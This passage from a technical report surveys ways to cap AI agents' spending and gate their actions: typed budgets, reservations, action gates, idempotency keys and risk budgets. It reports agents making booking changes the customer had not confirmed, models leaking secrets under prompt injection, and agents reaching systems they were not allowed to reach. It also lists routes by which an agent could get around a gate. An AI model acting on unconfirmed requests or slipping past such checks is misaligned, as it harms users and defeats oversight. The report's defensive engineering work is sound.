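The researcher collected cases from GitHub, where open-source projects keep public lists of reported problems. The search covered agent projects with at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, that either offered a cost limit or had a report of overspending. In their lists, the researcher looked for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 remained, from 21 projects and the years 2023 to 2026:

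| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed overrun | 63 |
| Missing or broken limit that a maintainer acknowledged | 28 |
| Request for a budget feature | 14 |
| Borderline | 5 |

One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days. The largest reported loss was about $2,150.

A second person independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.837, so the labels are fairly reliable. But the figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that doesn't exactly match these labels. The raters agreed much less about the causes of the overruns, with a kappa of 0.44. The most common cause, found in 27 entries, was an agent that kept retrying a failed step.

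The catalogue shows that similar overruns recur in independently developed projects. It cannot show how common they are, because the researcher chose projects partly for having such problems and did not know how many agents ran without any. As a check, the researcher examined 20 popular agent projects without selecting for cost problems and found possible cases in 12. Only one person classified these cases, and the result still doesn't show what share of agents overspend.

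The researcher also found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user paid for it. This is weak evidence that prevention is rare, since people seldom report an overrun that never happened.

### Four operations on a budget

The library stores a budget as a whole number of units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. In simplified notation, it has four main operations:

```
new   : amount → Budget                        // only for authorized code
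spend : (Budget, amount) → (Budget, Receipt)   // or an error
split : (Budget, amount) → (Budget, Budget)    // or an error
merge : (Budget, Budget) → Budget
```

The last three consume every budget they receive. `spend` returns the remainder and a receipt, which the program later uses to settle the cost.

Suppose an agent has 100 units and splits off 40 for a helper. The agent spends 50 of its remaining 60, and the helper spends 30. Each has 10 units left, which `merge` combines into a budget of 20. The units spent and the units left still add up to the original 100 (50 + 30 + 20). Because Rust moves values instead of copying them, the compiler rejects a program that clones a budget, spends the same one twice, or uses the original after a split.

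Unlike in the earlier Idris example, the compiler can't check that the parts add up, because the type `Budget` doesn't include the amount. The code inside `split` has to do the sum correctly, so it is part of the trusted base.

An affine type is enough for a spending limit. If the helper crashes and drops its 40 units, the agents can spend at most 60, which is within the limit. A lost receipt can't cause overspending either, because the program has already deducted the maximum cost. A linear type would force the programmer to deal with leftover budget after every error. The researcher considers this needless work, though an affine program can lose units that another agent could have used.

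Creating budgets, like minting coins, needs separate protection. A program can call `new` only if it holds a special permission value, so a reviewer can find every place that creates budgets. The library contains no `unsafe` code, but a typical Rust agent depends on more than 100 other packages, and unsafe code in any of them could forge a budget.

### Ownership at compile time, subtraction at run time

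The type prevents duplication, but the spending limit itself comes from ordinary subtraction while the program runs:

```
reserved  = estimated input × input price + output limit × output price
if reserved > remaining: refuse the call
remaining = remaining − reserved
actual    = cost of the call, from the provider's usage report
remaining = remaining + (reserved − actual)
```

The program reserves an upper bound before the call and settles the actual cost afterwards. If the call fails, the whole reservation stays deducted.

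Suppose one agent has a budget of 60 units, reserves 31 for each call and pays 23:

| Step | Remaining | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve the first call | 29 | 31 | 0 |
| Settle it | 37 | 0 | 23 |
| Reserve the second call | 6 | 31 | 23 |
| Settle it | 14 | 0 | 46 |

The library refuses a third call because it would have to reserve 31 and only 14 is left. Each row adds up to 60, so spending stays within the limit as long as no call costs more than its reservation. The preprint's formal claim is instead that total reservations never exceed the budget. This is false with refunds, since the two reservations here total 62, but the limit still holds because the first refund makes room for the second reservation.

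The affine type prevents safe Rust code from copying the budget to exceed this limit. It does not ensure that the reservations are large enough, and code that contacts the provider directly does not need a budget.

### Three agents with one budget

The researcher tested what happens when three agents run at the same time under a limit of 60 units. Each wants to make one call to the model Claude Haiku 4.5, with an estimated cost of 31 and an actual cost of 23. In the unguarded Python version:

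1. Each agent checks whether 31 units are available. Nobody has recorded any spending yet, so all three checks succeed.
2. All three agents call the provider and wait.
3. Each agent records its cost of 23 units, and the total is 3 × 23 = 69.

This version overspent in all 30 runs. Four other designs never did:

| Design | Limit | Runs over the limit | Calls allowed | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
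| Python, unguarded | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Python, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

The lock makes the check and the reservation one indivisible step. After the first agent reserves 31 units, only 29 remain, so the other two agents can't make their calls. In the first split design, each agent receives 20 units, which is too little for any call. With a limit of 100, each receives 33, and all three calls go through.

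These results are weaker evidence for the Rust designs than they look. The first split design avoided overspending by doing no work. In the second, even unguarded agents would have stayed within the limit, because 69 is less than 100. The last design used a shorter request that cost only 1 unit, so three calls would have cost 3. The researcher also set the model to give nearly the same answer each time, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one.

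The better evidence for the type comes from the compiler. The researcher translated the unguarded program into three Rust versions. In the first, two agents used the same budget, in the second, one agent cloned it, and in the third, the program used the budget again after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A Python programmer can prevent the overspending with a lock, but Python still runs the program if the programmer forgets the lock.

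This advantage applies to at most 11 of the catalogue's 110 entries, the ones that involve overspending through delegation. Most of the incidents come from Python frameworks, which cannot use the Rust type without a rewrite.

### One agent and a four-line counter

A single agent that makes one call at a time needs no lock, because nothing else can spend from the budget between the check and the deduction. The researcher compared the library with a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates. Neither exceeded the limit in 30 runs, so the type made no difference to the outcome.

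Both check the cost before a call, which many existing tools don't do. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 and a limit of 2,000 units, five other set-ups overspent in all 30 runs, while the library never did. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost. The other two tracked money but recorded the cost of a call only after it ended, so one call could take the total past the limit.

Counting steps is a poor way to limit spending because one step can cost far more than another, which is also the problem with mispriced gas. In a test across several providers, one agent with a step limit spent almost 14 times its allowance.

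The quality of the estimate also matters. In the same test, a Python imitation of the library with a cruder estimate spent 168% of the limit on Claude Haiku 4.5. The Rust library spent nothing on that model, because its estimate for the first call alone exceeded the limit of 540 units.

### Four assumptions that types cannot check

The run-time limit is sound only under conditions that a compiler cannot verify: the estimate must never undercount the input, and the provider must respect the output limit, report usage accurately and keep its prices the same.

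For the first, the library uses the request's length in bytes. A text token normally covers at least one byte, so a request normally has no more text tokens than bytes. In one set of tests on 243 requests, the estimate was never too low. But a provider can add its own text, such as descriptions of the tools a model may use, and can change how it divides text into tokens.

The second assumption is harder to assess for models that produce *reasoning* before the visible answer. Providers charge for this reasoning even when they hide it. The preprint claims that the hidden text is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the output limit does not cover it. If so, reservations can be far too small. At half a unit per text token, a program with an output limit of 100 text tokens would reserve 50 units. If the model produced 900 text tokens of hidden reasoning and a 100-token answer,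 the output would cost 500 units.

The providers' documentation contradicts this claim for many current models. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* describes `max_tokens` as a hard cap on reasoning and response text together, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* gives the same rule for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. A reply on OpenAI's forum, in *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, recommends `max_output_tokens` to cap the same total.

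With such a limit, the model in the example would stop after 100 text tokens, possibly before writing any of its answer. The programmer would have to raise the limit to 1,000 and reserve 500 units. The second assumption would then hold, but each call would reserve ten times as much of the budget.

A limit that is too low can also waste money. Users in the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* reported that a call could reach its limit and return no text, with all the output counted as reasoning. One removed the limit to make the program work but regretted losing the hard cap on costs.

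Anthropic's *Extended thinking* allows an exception when Claude alternates between reasoning and using tools. The reasoning allowance `budget_tokens` can then be larger than `max_tokens`, because it covers all the reasoning in one turn. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *extended thinking* sets the limit in this mode at the whole context window of 200,000 text tokens. At half a unit per token, a reservation for the worst case would be 100,000 units, or $1.

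The preprint recommends `budget_tokens` as a main safeguard for Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic describes it as a target rather than a strict cap. AWS says that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects requests that use it.

The third assumption matters because refunds depend on the usage report. Suppose the program reserves 31 units for a call that costs 23, but the provider reports only 10. The program then refunds 21 units instead of 8, so it can spend 13 units that the provider has already charged for. The program can't detect the error by counting the text it receives, because Anthropic, for example, may return only a summary of the model's reasoning but charges for all of it.

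The catalogue's author found four reports of missing or incorrect usage figures in Pydantic AI, an agent framework, and simulated 1,000 sessions for each of several degrees of under-reporting:

| Reported share of the actual cost | Sessions over the limit | Average overspend |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 13.9% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend in the third case to 22.9%. The library does not do this comparison itself. A programmer can also avoid relying on usage reports by never taking refunds. The agent with 60 units would then stop after one call, because the remaining 29 units are too few to reserve another.

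Finally, the program calculates costs from a stored price list. If the provider raised its prices by half, the call that cost 23 units would cost 34.5, more than its reservation of 31. Unlike Ethereum's gas charges, a provider's prices can change without an update to the program.

### The cost of reserving too much

The library's default estimate typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very large reservations. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls reduced the median to 2.1. Counting the text tokens exactly brought the ratio close to 1, but added about one to two seconds to each call.

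Most of the excess returns to the budget after the call. The cost therefore depends on how much the agent can still reserve near the end of its budget, and on how many calls run at once. The researcher tried the library with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, on 40 tasks with a limit of $0.05. The program completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost:

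```
average cost per task      = $0.0404 / 22      ≈ $0.0018
average reservation        = 5.64 × $0.0018    ≈ $0.010
budget left after 22 tasks = $0.05 − $0.0404   = $0.0096
```

The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more average tasks, but it was too small for one average reservation.

Simultaneous calls make the problem worse, because their reservations overlap. If each call costs 10 units but reserves 60, a budget of 100 allows only one call at a time, although it could pay for ten. For models that reason at length, the researcher observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

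### Limits that the provider enforces

A provider can also enforce a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic offer spending limits for a whole organization or workspace, and AWS can cut off access to Bedrock when spending passes a threshold. A faulty agent can't get around such a limit by copying a number or skipping a check, and the provider measures usage with the same records it uses for billing.

For an application with only one provider, the preprint recommends the provider's spending limit over its own library. This limit is less useful for dividing money among agents, because if three agents share an account with a limit of $30, one of them can spend all of it. It also doesn't cover spending with other providers, so accounts at two providers with limits of $30 each allow $60 in total. A programmer can set both a provider limit for the account and smaller budgets inside the program.

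OpenAI documents `max_output_tokens` as a cap on how much text a model generates in one call, so it bounds that call's output cost but not the number of calls. Anthropic has a budget for an agent's whole task, including reasoning and tool use. The model receives a running countdown and can finish its work before the budget runs out. But Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls this limit advisory, so it cannot replace a cap.

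### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan's framework, Agent Contracts, works with existing Python tools. Besides money, a contract can limit text tokens, calls, searches and time, and it can specify what counts as success. When an agent delegates work, its helpers' budgets must not total more than its own.

Ye and Tan tested this rule on 50 research topics, each with three agents that worked in sequence. They report no violations in the amounts allocated, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 text tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can measure a call's usage only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. Ye and Tan acknowledge this limitation.

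They recommend reserving 10% to 15% of the total for unexpected use. If the total had been 100,000 text tokens and the reserve 15,000, that agent's excess of 16,000 would have used the whole reserve and 1,000 tokens from the other agents' shares.

In a second experiment, agents wrote and corrected code for 70 problems. Agents with contracts used 90% fewer text tokens than those without. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60% for those without, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the budget, because the agents with contracts also had at most three rounds of corrections instead of six, and instructions stating how much they had left.

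Agent Contracts can also block a call in advance if the programmer requests a check before each one. In the preprint's comparison at a limit of 2,000 units, Agent Contracts, Token Budgets and a Python counter with a lock all allowed one call and blocked the second. The Rust type again has the advantage that the compiler rejects copies of a budget. Agent Contracts is more practical for a team that already uses Python or wants to limit time and searches as well.

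### A refund that comes too early

Token Budgets works inside one running program. If agents run on several computers, a lost message can lead to overspending even when every allocation is correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which workers A and B may each make one payment:

| Event | Payments still available | Payments made |
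|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request, and the reply is delayed | 0 | 1 |
| The system gives up on A and refunds its unit | 1 | 1 |
| B uses the refunded unit | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

The refund was a mistake because a missing reply did not show that the payment had failed. Kleppmann's paused client caused a similar problem when its write arrived after its lock had expired. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the unit stays reserved until a trusted gateway confirms the payment or proves that it did not happen and can no longer happen. If the gateway can do neither, the system writes the unit off, which may lose a payment it could have made but prevents a third one.

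Token Budgets takes the same cautious approach within one program by keeping the full reservation after a failed call. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a related safeguard for minting. Its system, CapLease, stores one permanent record for each action that a user confirms. If an agent repeats an authorization request after a crash, it receives the existing record instead of a new budget.

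Zhu and Wang also show why agents that may lose contact with each other need separate budgets before they disconnect. Suppose two disconnected agents share one remaining unit. Neither can tell whether the other has spent it, so if both are allowed to spend it, they can spend two units in total. If one agent owns the unit, it can keep working, while the other has to wait until they reconnect.

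## Checking an agent's requests before they take effect

Token Budgets limits what an agent spends on its own model calls. Many agents can also pay bills, delete files or change bookings, and a language model's output determines when they take these actions. No type checker can establish what that output will be, but a program can treat it as a request and use a *gate* to determine whether to carry it out.

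### From text to action

Suppose a model writes that it wants to pay a hotel $60. This text has no effect until some program acts on it. In outline, the gate does the following:

```
action         = parse(text)             // Pay { to: hotel, dollars: 60 }
check that this agent may pay this hotel
(budget, hold) = reserve(budget, 60)     // or refuse
outcome        = perform(action, credentials)
budget         = settle(budget, hold, outcome)
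```

`parse` turns the text into one of a fixed set of typed actions and rejects text that matches none of them. `reserve` and `settle` work as in Token Budgets. Credentials, such as the secret key that a payment provider requires, exist only inside the gate.

The budget is an affine token that never leaves checked code. The model's input may include the balance, and its output may repeat a request a hundred times or include a claim to have $1 million, but copying text doesn't copy the token. Schuermann and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for foreign libraries, which receive a symbol while the real value stays in Rust's memory.

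The network itself therefore needs no type. But the gate can limit the model's actions only if every route from the model to an effect passes through it. Security engineers call this condition *complete mediation*.

A gate can check a whole program before it runs, change the list of tools a model can choose from, or check each operation just before it happens. Researchers built a system of each kind in 2026.

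### Scala types that track access but not use

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the agent write programs in Scala, a general-purpose language. Their system, TACIT, runs a program only if it type-checks. A *capability* here is a value that gives code access to something, such as a file or the network, and a function's type lists the capabilities it may use. If `f` is a file, then:

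```
s => s.toUpperCase         : String -> String       // uses no capability
s => { f.write(s); s }     : String ->{f} String    // may use f
```

TACIT puts confidential text in a wrapper that accepts only pure functions. A program can therefore change a secret to capital letters but cannot write it to an ordinary file. It can also send the secret to a separate, trusted model for a summary, and the summary stays in the wrapper. If the program prints the result, the user sees the text and the agent sees asterisks. The agent's code may not use Scala features that bypass type checking, such as unchecked type conversions.

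Odersky and colleagues tested this with a software project that contained passwords and other secrets. In 120 trials per model, the agent had an ordinary task but also encountered a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext.

| Model | Wrapper | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
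|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | yes | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | no | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them. The perfect scores are less surprising because the test measured exactly the property the types enforce. On AgentDojo, a general benchmark for prompt injection, one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel and only quoted reviews in which the attacker recommended another.

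The agents performed about as well when they wrote Scala as when they used ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On a set of real software bugs, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

However, the types don't count uses. These two functions have the same type, `() ->{f} Unit`:

```
() => f.append("x")
() => for i <- 1 to 1000 do f.append("x")
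```

If `f` were a capability to make payments, a program that passed the type checker could pay once or a thousand times. Odersky and colleagues use "budget", which they write that code cannot exceed, to mean the set of capabilities the code holds, and they leave limits on the rate of use to future work.

The same research group has since added single use to Scala. Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *System Capybara*, point out that the list of capabilities in a type does not record whether a program has already consumed one. Their extension lets a function declare that it consumes an argument, after which the compiler rejects every other reference to the same value. A payment function could then look like this:

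```
def pay(consume b: Budget^, amount: Int): Budget^

val b1 = pay(b0, 60)
val b2 = pay(b0, 60)    // error: the program has already consumed b0
```

Unlike Rust, Scala still lets a program keep several references to a value by default, and enforces single use only where a function requires it. Scala's *Separation Checking* calls this linear access, but it is affine in this report's terms because a program may leave `b1` unused. The type also doesn't include an amount, so `pay` has to subtract the 60 itself, as `spend` does in Token Budgets.

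A budget in TACIT would need an exclusive type. Adding `consume` to TACIT's functions would not be enough, because TACIT declares its file, network and process capabilities as shared, and Scala's `consume` rule exempts shared capabilities. The budget would also have to persist across programs, because an agent submits many, and in one of TACIT's modes each starts in a fresh interpreter. If trusted code gave every program a new budget of $100, ten programs could spend $1,000 without breaking a rule. The balance should therefore be stored in the gate, outside any code the agent writes.

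### Withholding tools until the customer agrees

Most agents choose one tool at a time from a list rather than submitting whole programs, and their instructions state the rules. An airline may tell its agent to describe each change to a booking and wait for the customer's "yes" before making it. The agent can call the tool for changing bookings before the customer answers, so the airline relies on the model to wait.

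Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library that removes the tool from the list until the rule allows its use. The programmer declares in which state of the conversation each tool is legal and which state follows. For an agent that handles refunds:

```
start              verify_identity     →  verified, or denied
verified           propose_refund      →  awaiting_approval
awaiting_approval  (a person decides)  →  refunded, or denied
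```

In the state `start`, the model may call only `verify_identity`. If it requests another tool, the library returns an error before any of that tool's code runs. This is a run-time version of Tov and Pucella's socket tokens, which let a program connect a socket only while it is in its initial state.

Concordat also checks the protocol when a programmer defines it. It rejects a protocol with a state that cannot lead to any outcome, and an agent that extends another but bypasses the original's rules, for example with an `instant_refund` tool that leads straight from `start` to `refunded`.

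Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays the customer and another the agent. The protocol had two states, and the tools that change bookings were available only after a message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah". The simulated customers had instructions to resist the first request for confirmation with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

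| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. In most of the tasks that only the standard agent passed with Claude Haiku 5.5, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to ask again instead, and used them in the gpt-4.1 runs.

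The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the gate and the measurement use the same definition of a confirmation. The gate withholds the tools until it finds a "yes", so it cannot fail a test that looks for the same word. The standard agent's violations are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of them, and only two messages, both saying "go ahead", could count as consent.

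The benchmark's own score missed most of the violations it could have revealed. In the first set of runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Neither agent broke the rule when customers cooperated, so a test with only cooperative customers would have found no problem.

A keyword is also a poor test of consent, because "Yes, but not that one" would unlock the tools. In this protocol, one "yes" unlocks every tool that changes bookings until the customer writes again, so the model could describe one change, get a "yes" and then make a different change or several. A stricter gate would treat the confirmation as a single-use token for one particular change.

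### A split of minus 50 dollars

Concordat gives each agent a budget of text tokens, tool calls and dollars. An agent that hands work to another splits its budget, as in Token Budgets. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. With a budget of $100, a split of −50 has this effect:

```
child  = −50
parent = 100 − (−50) = 150
total  = 150 + (−50) = 100
```

The two parts still total $100, so a check that they add up would pass. But the parent can now spend $150, which is $50 more than the original budget, and the child's negative balance does not prevent this. The rule for splitting budgets must therefore also require that neither part is negative. In the earlier Idris example, a type for non-negative whole numbers would enforce this, whereas Python code has to check it.

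The same version also let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both bugs and requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. Both were in the gate's own code, and no restriction on the model would have compensated for them.

### Checking at the last moment

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for agents that change while they run. An agent can write itself a new tool, start other agents, or save its state and resume later. Each of these steps adds to what it can request. The system keeps what an agent can request separate from what it is allowed to do by checking requests at the operation that touches the file, server or account, regardless of which tool they came through.

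An operation goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent is still running
- it has permission for this operation on this resource
- the operation falls within the limits of the current task
- a fixed policy or a person approves
- enough budget remains
- the request goes through a typed operation of the system

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. An agent that has $100 but no permission to pay the hotel cannot pay it, even if a person clicks "approve". A one-time approval covers one operation with exact arguments and expires once the agent uses it, unlike the "yes" in Sikaroudi's test.

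The system checks a request's conditions again immediately before acting on it, because permissions and files can change after approval. For example, to edit a code repository, an agent must supply an identifier for the version it last read. The system locks the repository, compares that version with the current one, and refuses the edit if they differ. This check resembles Kleppmann's fencing tokens.

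Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks, with no language model involved, on Agent libOS and on three simpler set-ups:

| Set-up | Unauthorized effects | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calls | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation inside each tool | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Whole categories of tools forbidden | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |

The simpler set-ups lack the protections under test, so their failures are weak evidence about carefully built alternatives. Some of Agent libOS's own checks also overlapped. It still allowed no unauthorized effects without the approval step, so these tasks don't show what approval adds to safety. All 12 test runs with a real model were safe and completed their tasks, but they used only one model configuration and small artificial tasks.

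### A 60-dollar payment with no reply

All the checks so far run before the request leaves the gate, so they don't help determine what the gate should record when it gets no answer.

Suppose an agent has $100 and asks to pay the hotel $60. The gate reserves $60, which leaves $40, and sends the request to a payment provider. Then the connection times out. Either the request never arrived, or the provider made the payment and its reply got lost. Nothing on the gate's side distinguishes the two cases. The gate can refund the reservation, send the request again, or keep the $60 charged:

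| Response | Gate's balance | If the provider had not paid | If the provider had paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $100 | Correct balance, hotel unpaid | $60 spent, balance $60 too high |
| Retry under the same reservation | $40 | $60 spent, correct balance | $120 spent, $20 over the limit |
| Charge the maximum | $40 | $0 spent, $60 unusable | $60 spent, correct balance |

After a mistaken refund, the agent could spend another $100, for a total of $160. The table shows the retry as succeeding, but a gate that made a separate reservation for it would refuse it, because only $40 is left. This protection depends on the amounts. If the bill were $30, the gate could reserve it twice and still have $40. The hotel would then be paid twice, even though the gate's accounts were correct and the total was within the limit.

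Charging the maximum is the only one of the three responses that never breaks the limit. However, the hotel may stay unpaid and the $60 may sit unused until somebody finds out what happened. An unreliable connection can use up the whole budget this way without a single successful payment.

As in Zhu and Wang's protocol, a refund is safe only after proof that the payment did not happen and can no longer happen.

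Zhang handles the problem in three stages. Before sending anything, Agent libOS records the intended operation and reserves the permission and the budget, all in one database transaction. It then sends the request, and afterwards settles the reservation according to the outcome. If the system crashes along the way, it uses the record when it restarts:

| State at the crash | What the restarted system does |
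|---|---|
| No record | Nothing, because it sent no request |
| Record exists, and the system certifies that it sent nothing | Releases the reservation |
| It may have sent the request | Marks the outcome as unknown, uses up the permission, charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and does not resend |

After the timeout, the $60 payment would stay charged, and a task that depends on it would wait for a person's attention. A designer would have to add dollars to Agent libOS's budgets, which cover quantities such as calls, bytes, text tokens and running time, but the procedure would be the same.

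### Idempotency keys and receipts

A provider can make retries safe by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the gate attaches to a request. The provider stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying a second time.

| | First request lost | First reply lost |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The provider receives nothing | The provider pays $60 and stores the key |
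| Second attempt, same key | The provider pays $60 and stores the key | The provider finds the key and returns the stored result |
| Total paid | $60 | $60 |
| Gate's balance | $40 | $40 |

The gate no longer needs to know which case it is in, because the same action is correct in both. This works only under several conditions:

- The gate saves the key before it sends the request. If it crashed without a saved key, it would create a new one after restarting, and the provider would pay again.
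- The provider records the key and makes the payment as one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could crash after paying but before storing the key.
- The provider keeps the key for as long as a retry might arrive.
- The gate assigns the keys, and a repeated request for the same payment gets the same key.

The last condition is hard to meet with a language model. After an error message, a model may request the payment again, perhaps in different words. If the gate treats this as a new action, it creates a new key, and the provider correctly makes two payments. But two identical requests can also be two genuine purchases, such as a room for each of two guests. The text alone may not be enough to distinguish a retry from a second purchase. CapLease avoids the problem by tying each permission to an action the user has confirmed.

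When the gate should not resend the request, it can use the key to look up a *receipt*, the provider's own record of what it did. If the receipt shows a payment of $60, the gate settles at $60. If it shows that the provider permanently rejected the request, the gate releases the money. Without a receipt, the reservation stays in place.

Agent libOS uses a provider's receipts only where a programmer has defined how to obtain and interpret them. Zhang interrupted the system at six points in a task and used a separate ledger to record what the test provider had done. After each restart, the system had sent the request at most once. Zhang does not claim that every operation happens exactly once, because that also depends on the provider.

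### What the gate takes on trust

Complete mediation is the hardest of the gate's assumptions to check, because the designer may have overlooked ways around the gate. An agent could bypass it using a payment key in a file it can read, or a browser already logged in to a bank. General-purpose tools also provide a way around, since an agent that may run any program can use one to open a network connection even if the typed operations don't allow it.

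TACIT and Agent libOS both have this limit. Once TACIT's agent starts an external program, Scala's types no longer apply, and safety depends on the list of permitted commands. Agent libOS restricts how an agent may use the version-control program Git, but an agent with permission to run other native programs could start Git through one of them. Odersky et al. and Zhang both recommend adding an operating-system sandbox or similar isolation. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 agents under evaluation accessed external systems they were not supposed to reach.

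The gate also depends on correct *tool wrappers*, the code that turns typed actions into real ones. If a wrapper passes 60 to a provider that counts in units of ten dollars, the hotel receives $600 while the gate records $60. The airline protocol in Sikaroudi's test also relied on the benchmark's labels for tools that change bookings. If one of those tools had been labeled as a lookup, the model could have used it without confirmation.

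Some tools are hard to wrap safely because their arguments can do so much. Git's options and settings can make it run other programs or send data to a different server, so a wrapper that blocks a few dangerous options will probably miss others. Zhang instead offers a fixed set of operations and gives the model no way to pass arbitrary arguments.

Finally, the gate relies on providers to report payments honestly. Receipts come from an outside party, like the usage reports that Token Budgets relies on for its refunds. If a provider pays twice under one key but reports a single payment, the gate's balance stays at $40 even though the account has lost $120. Comparing the balance with an independent bank statement would reveal the error, but only after the money has left the account.

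A gate can approve a harmful action even when all these assumptions hold. A prompt injection may cause the model to pay $60 to a permitted recipient for something the user never wanted. That payment reduces a dollar budget by $60, as a useful one would, however much harm it does.

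## Charging a risk budget for irreversible actions

A gate could distinguish harmful payments from useful ones if its budget counted expected harm instead of dollars. The gate would then need an estimate of each action's effects on the outside world, which is much harder to obtain than a price.

### A verifier and its world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general design for systems that limit harm in this way. It has three parts:

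- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not

For an agent that makes payments, the world model might estimate how likely each recipient is to be a fraudster. The specification might cap the chance of paying any fraudster at 1% a year. Nobody has to understand the neural network that proposes the payments, because the verifier can check the network's outputs.

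The verifier's result holds only relative to the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90.5% for 100 steps but only 36.8% for 1,000.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Engineers can model an aircraft's controls by hand, but probably not a whole economy. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the accurate model might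 exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can check.

The British research agency ARIA funds a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to demonstrate such gatekeepers and build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through them. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would no longer pay for specialized AI systems for this, because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Dalrymple, who had led the programme, later handed it over to Nora Ammann (ARIA, 2026).

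*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out the revised plan, which moves the £18 million to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The tools should still be able to express specifications that bound the probability of harm, but the first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027. On its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The risk budgets that researchers have tested so far are much narrower than the original plan. They assign each action a risk score and add up the scores.

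### Adding up the chance of a disaster

Suppose the specification limits the chance of a disaster, such as the permanent loss of a customer database, to 1%. The gate starts with a budget of 1% and deducts each action's probability of causing the disaster. After actions with probabilities of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.2%, it has 0.1% left, so it blocks another action with a probability of 0.2%.

To see why this works, let pₜ be the probability that action t causes a disaster, given everything that has happened before it, and let B be the budget:

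```
P(at least one disaster) ≤ expected number of disasters
                         = expected value of (p₁ + p₂ + …)
                         ≤ B
```

The first line holds because the number of disasters is at least 1 whenever any disaster happens. The second holds because each action adds its own probability to the expected number. The third holds because the gate never lets the sum exceed B.

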